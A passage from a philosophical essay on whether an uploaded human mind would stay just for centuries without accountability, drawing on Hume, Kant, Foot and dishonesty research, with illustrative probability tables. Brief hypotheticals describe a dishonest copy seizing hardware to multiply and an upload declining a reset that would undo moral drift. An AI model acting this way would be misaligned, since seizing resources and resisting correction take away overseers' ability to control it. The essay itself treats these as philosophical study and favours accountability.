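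A more basic difficulty is that migrants' norms change because they live among new neighbours with different norms, whereas the teacher has left everybody and has nobody new to imitate. Her norms might stay the same because she has no others to adopt, or they might drift.

Few people have lived alone long enough to help decide between these possibilities. Christopher Knight spent 27 years in the woods of Maine and hardly spoke to anyone. He committed about a thousand burglaries, mostly for food and supplies, before police caught him in 2013. He told the journalist Michael Finkel that he had known each time that he was doing wrong. If he was telling the truth, he kept his conscience through decades of near-total solitude but stole anyway. He is only one man, though, and he stole partly to eat, whereas the teacher does not need food.

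All this evidence covers years or decades, and much of it concerns parking violations. Even if we knew from the diplomats' records exactly how much restraint a person keeps after five years, we could not work out how much would be left after five hundred.

The teacher has one defence that no diplomat or hermit had. Like a member of Shulman's superorganism, she could restart every year from a copy saved on the first day, so any gradual loss of conscience could build up for only a year. She would lose her memories of the year, but she could keep a diary. However, the upload who has to agree to the restart has just lived through that year. If she already cares a little less about justice, she may decide that keeping her memories matters more than restarting.

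Making many copies and letting them live apart would be more dangerous. Suppose one of a hundred copies turns dishonest and seizes enough hardware to double the number of its own copies every year, while the 99 honest copies do not multiply. After seven years the 128 dishonest copies would be the majority, even though none of the honest ones had changed.

### Whether character is fixed or tested afresh

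Of the diplomats from countries with a strong rule of law, 92.4 per cent never left a ticket unpaid during stays of up to five years. Each diplomat may have had a small chance of leaving one unpaid, which most happened not to do. If 7.6 per cent of those with a clean record lapsed every five years, about 21 per cent would still have a clean record after a century. Alternatively, 7.6 per cent may have been willing to ignore tickets while the rest never would, in which case 92.4 per cent would still have a clean record after a thousand years.

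The same uncertainty matters much more when the wrong is grave and the opportunities never end. Suppose first that character is tested afresh each time. Everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing a grave wrong at each opportunity, whatever they did before. The chance of still being innocent after n opportunities is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

Now suppose instead that character is fixed. Half of people would never commit the wrong, and the other half have a 1 in 1,000 chance each time. The share still innocent after n opportunities is

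½ + ½(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ.

These figures are imaginary, and serve only to illustrate how the two assumptions differ.

| Opportunities | Still innocent if everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance | Still innocent if half never would and half have a 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 50% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% | 50% |

The people with fixed characters look worse as a group after a thousand opportunities but better after ten thousand, because by then nearly all of them who would ever do wrong have done so. For a single upload, the percentages are chances, so the 50 per cent at the bottom of the last column means nobody knew at the start which half the teacher belonged to.

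If she had one such opportunity a day, she would reach ten thousand in about 27 years. If she ran at a thousand times human speed, those years would last ten days for everyone outside.

The two assumptions also imply different things about an upload with a clean record. If everyone has the same small chance of giving way each time, an upload that has resisted ten thousand temptations is as likely to give way to the next one as it was to the first. If character is fixed, about 73 per cent of those still innocent after a thousand opportunities would never give way, and after ten thousand nearly all of them would never do so. The teacher could then learn something about herself from her record, even though nobody else was watching.

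Aristotle's distinction fits the numbers fairly well. The people who would never do it are virtuous, or at least have no desire to commit this wrong, while self-controlled people have a small chance of failing each time. An ordinarily decent woman might be either, and she may not know which, because she has probably had very few chances to do grave wrong safely.

Some evidence suggests that people differ lastingly in how honest they are. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, measured the dishonesty of 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart. According to Boing Boing's *Study shows cheaters gonna cheat* (2025), participants played different games in which they could lie for money or to avoid tedious work, and no individual could be caught. The researchers found "notable consistency in dishonest behavior", which they attributed to people's dispositions.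 This counts against the idea that everyone has the same chance of cheating each time. But three tests cannot identify anyone who would never cheat, because a person with a one-in-ten chance of cheating each time would still be honest in all three about 73 per cent of the time.

Counting opportunities is also harder than it looks from the formulas. A woman who leaves a purse alone on Monday will probably leave it alone on Tuesday for the same reasons, so ten thousand identical purses may amount to a single test. The danger comes from new situations and new moods. An upload that lived quietly might meet few of either, while one that kept expanding its powers would keep meeting temptations nobody had faced before.

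Habit could also make the chance fall. Suppose the teacher starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving way, and each refusal reduces it by a thousandth of its current value. The chances she faces over an endless future then add up to only about 0.1, and she has about a 90 per cent chance of never doing the wrong. But the chance has to fall quickly enough. If it only halved each time the number of her refusals doubled, the total would grow without limit, and she would almost certainly give way eventually, although it might take an enormously long time.

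A first wrong could have the opposite effect. Suppose it raised her chance of doing wrong at each later opportunity from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The share of uploads still innocent after ten thousand opportunities would remain 37 per cent, but the rest would have committed about 59 grave wrongs each on average, compared with fewer than two if the first wrong had not changed the odds.

Psychologists call this kind of decline a slippery slope. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reviews research on how people talk themselves out of their moral standards. According to the review, this may be easier when the change is gradual or when people feel they have suffered injustice. The teacher would face both risks. She could begin by borrowing idle computers, and Smith thought that people on their own make too much of the injuries they have suffered. The review also mentions a tendency to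 cheat at the end of a series of opportunities. An upload that expected to live indefinitely would not feel that pressure, because no opportunity would look like its last.

### Whether she has a reason she no longer feels

Suppose that after three centuries the teacher has lost her conscience. She sees that another upload's hardware would be useful to her, and the thought of taking it does not trouble her. She may or may not still have a reason to leave it alone.

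Hume could not give the upload a reason to be just that would move her, because she has become like the knave whose heart does not rebel at villainy. Morris and Singpurwalla distinguish theories that base a person's reasons on self-interest from theories that base them on the person's aims, selfish or unselfish. If only her interests count, she never had much reason to be just, apart from avoiding guilt. If her aims count, as Foot thought in 1972, she had a reason on her first day because she cared about other people, and she lost it when she stopped caring.

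The awkward result is that the upload she robs loses just as much in the third century as it would have on the first day, yet she no longer has a reason not to rob it. A follower of Hume can reply that the robbery is as cruel as ever and that everyone else may still condemn it, but they have nothing left in her to appeal to.

Kant would say that the upload's reason to be just never depended on her caring, and that she still has it because she is still rational. His view suits an upload because it applies whether or not she is human, has a body or needs anyone. But Kantians still have to find the principle of rationality that their view requires, and her case does not supply it.

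In her later work, Foot would also say that the teacher still has a reason, and that her will is defective if she ignores it. Foot compares such a person to a wolf that shares the pack's food without joining the hunt. It does not matter that the teacher can do without other people's trust, because Foot judges an individual by how its kind lives.

It is hard to say what kind an upload belongs to. If the teacher still counts as a human being, Foot's standard applies to her. But uploads might come to live differently from humans, making copies instead of having children and depending on nobody. Human standards might then not apply to them, just as we don't judge an owl by how blue tits live. If uploads mostly lived by contracts and trade, as Hanson expects, they would need to trust one another's promises much as humans do. If they mostly lived alone, Foot would have to explain why a will like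 the teacher's was defective.

A reason that the teacher does not feel will not stop her from taking the hardware. Her beliefs about reasons on her first day may matter more. If she agrees with Kant, she will think that moral reasons would still apply to her even if she lost her conscience and stopped noticing them, and she may take precautions. If she agrees with Hume, she can take the same precautions because she cares today about the people who will be alive in three hundred years and knows that her later self may not.

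In either case she could restart from her saved copy, or give people she trusts the power to switch her off. A decent upload might therefore make itself accountable to others while it still wanted to, if it realised that its decency might not last.

### What each answer predicts

The table applies the answers to the teacher's upload as long as she remains unaccountable.

| Answer | What it predicts | Assumption that carries the prediction |
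|---|---|---|
| Glaucon | She does wrong as soon as she is sure that she is safe. | Only external checks ever restrained her. |
| Justice as a bargain (Hobbes, Gauthier) | She has no reason to be just, except to companions she wants to keep. | Her reasons depend on what other people can do for her or to her. |
| Justice as the health of the soul (Plato) | She stays just while her soul is in good order, and is worse off if she does wrong. | A person with a well-ordered soul does not wrong others. |
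| Virtue (Aristotle, McDowell) | She never gives way if she is virtuous, but probably does in the end if she is only self-controlled. | Some people have a character so firm that the wrong does not tempt them. |
| Conscience (Hume, Smith) | She is just at first, and stays so for as long as her conscience lasts. | Conscience can survive without other people's praise and blame. |
| Reputation as the origin of moral feelings | She goes on disliking injustice although nobody rewards her for it. | The feelings do not need the rewards that first produced them. |
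| Reputation as the motive for doing good | She stops being just once she has no audience. | She did good only in order to look good. |
| Justice as a reason in itself (Kant, the later Foot) | She still has a reason to be just, whatever she does. | A person can have a reason that she does not feel and, for Foot, an upload counts as human. |
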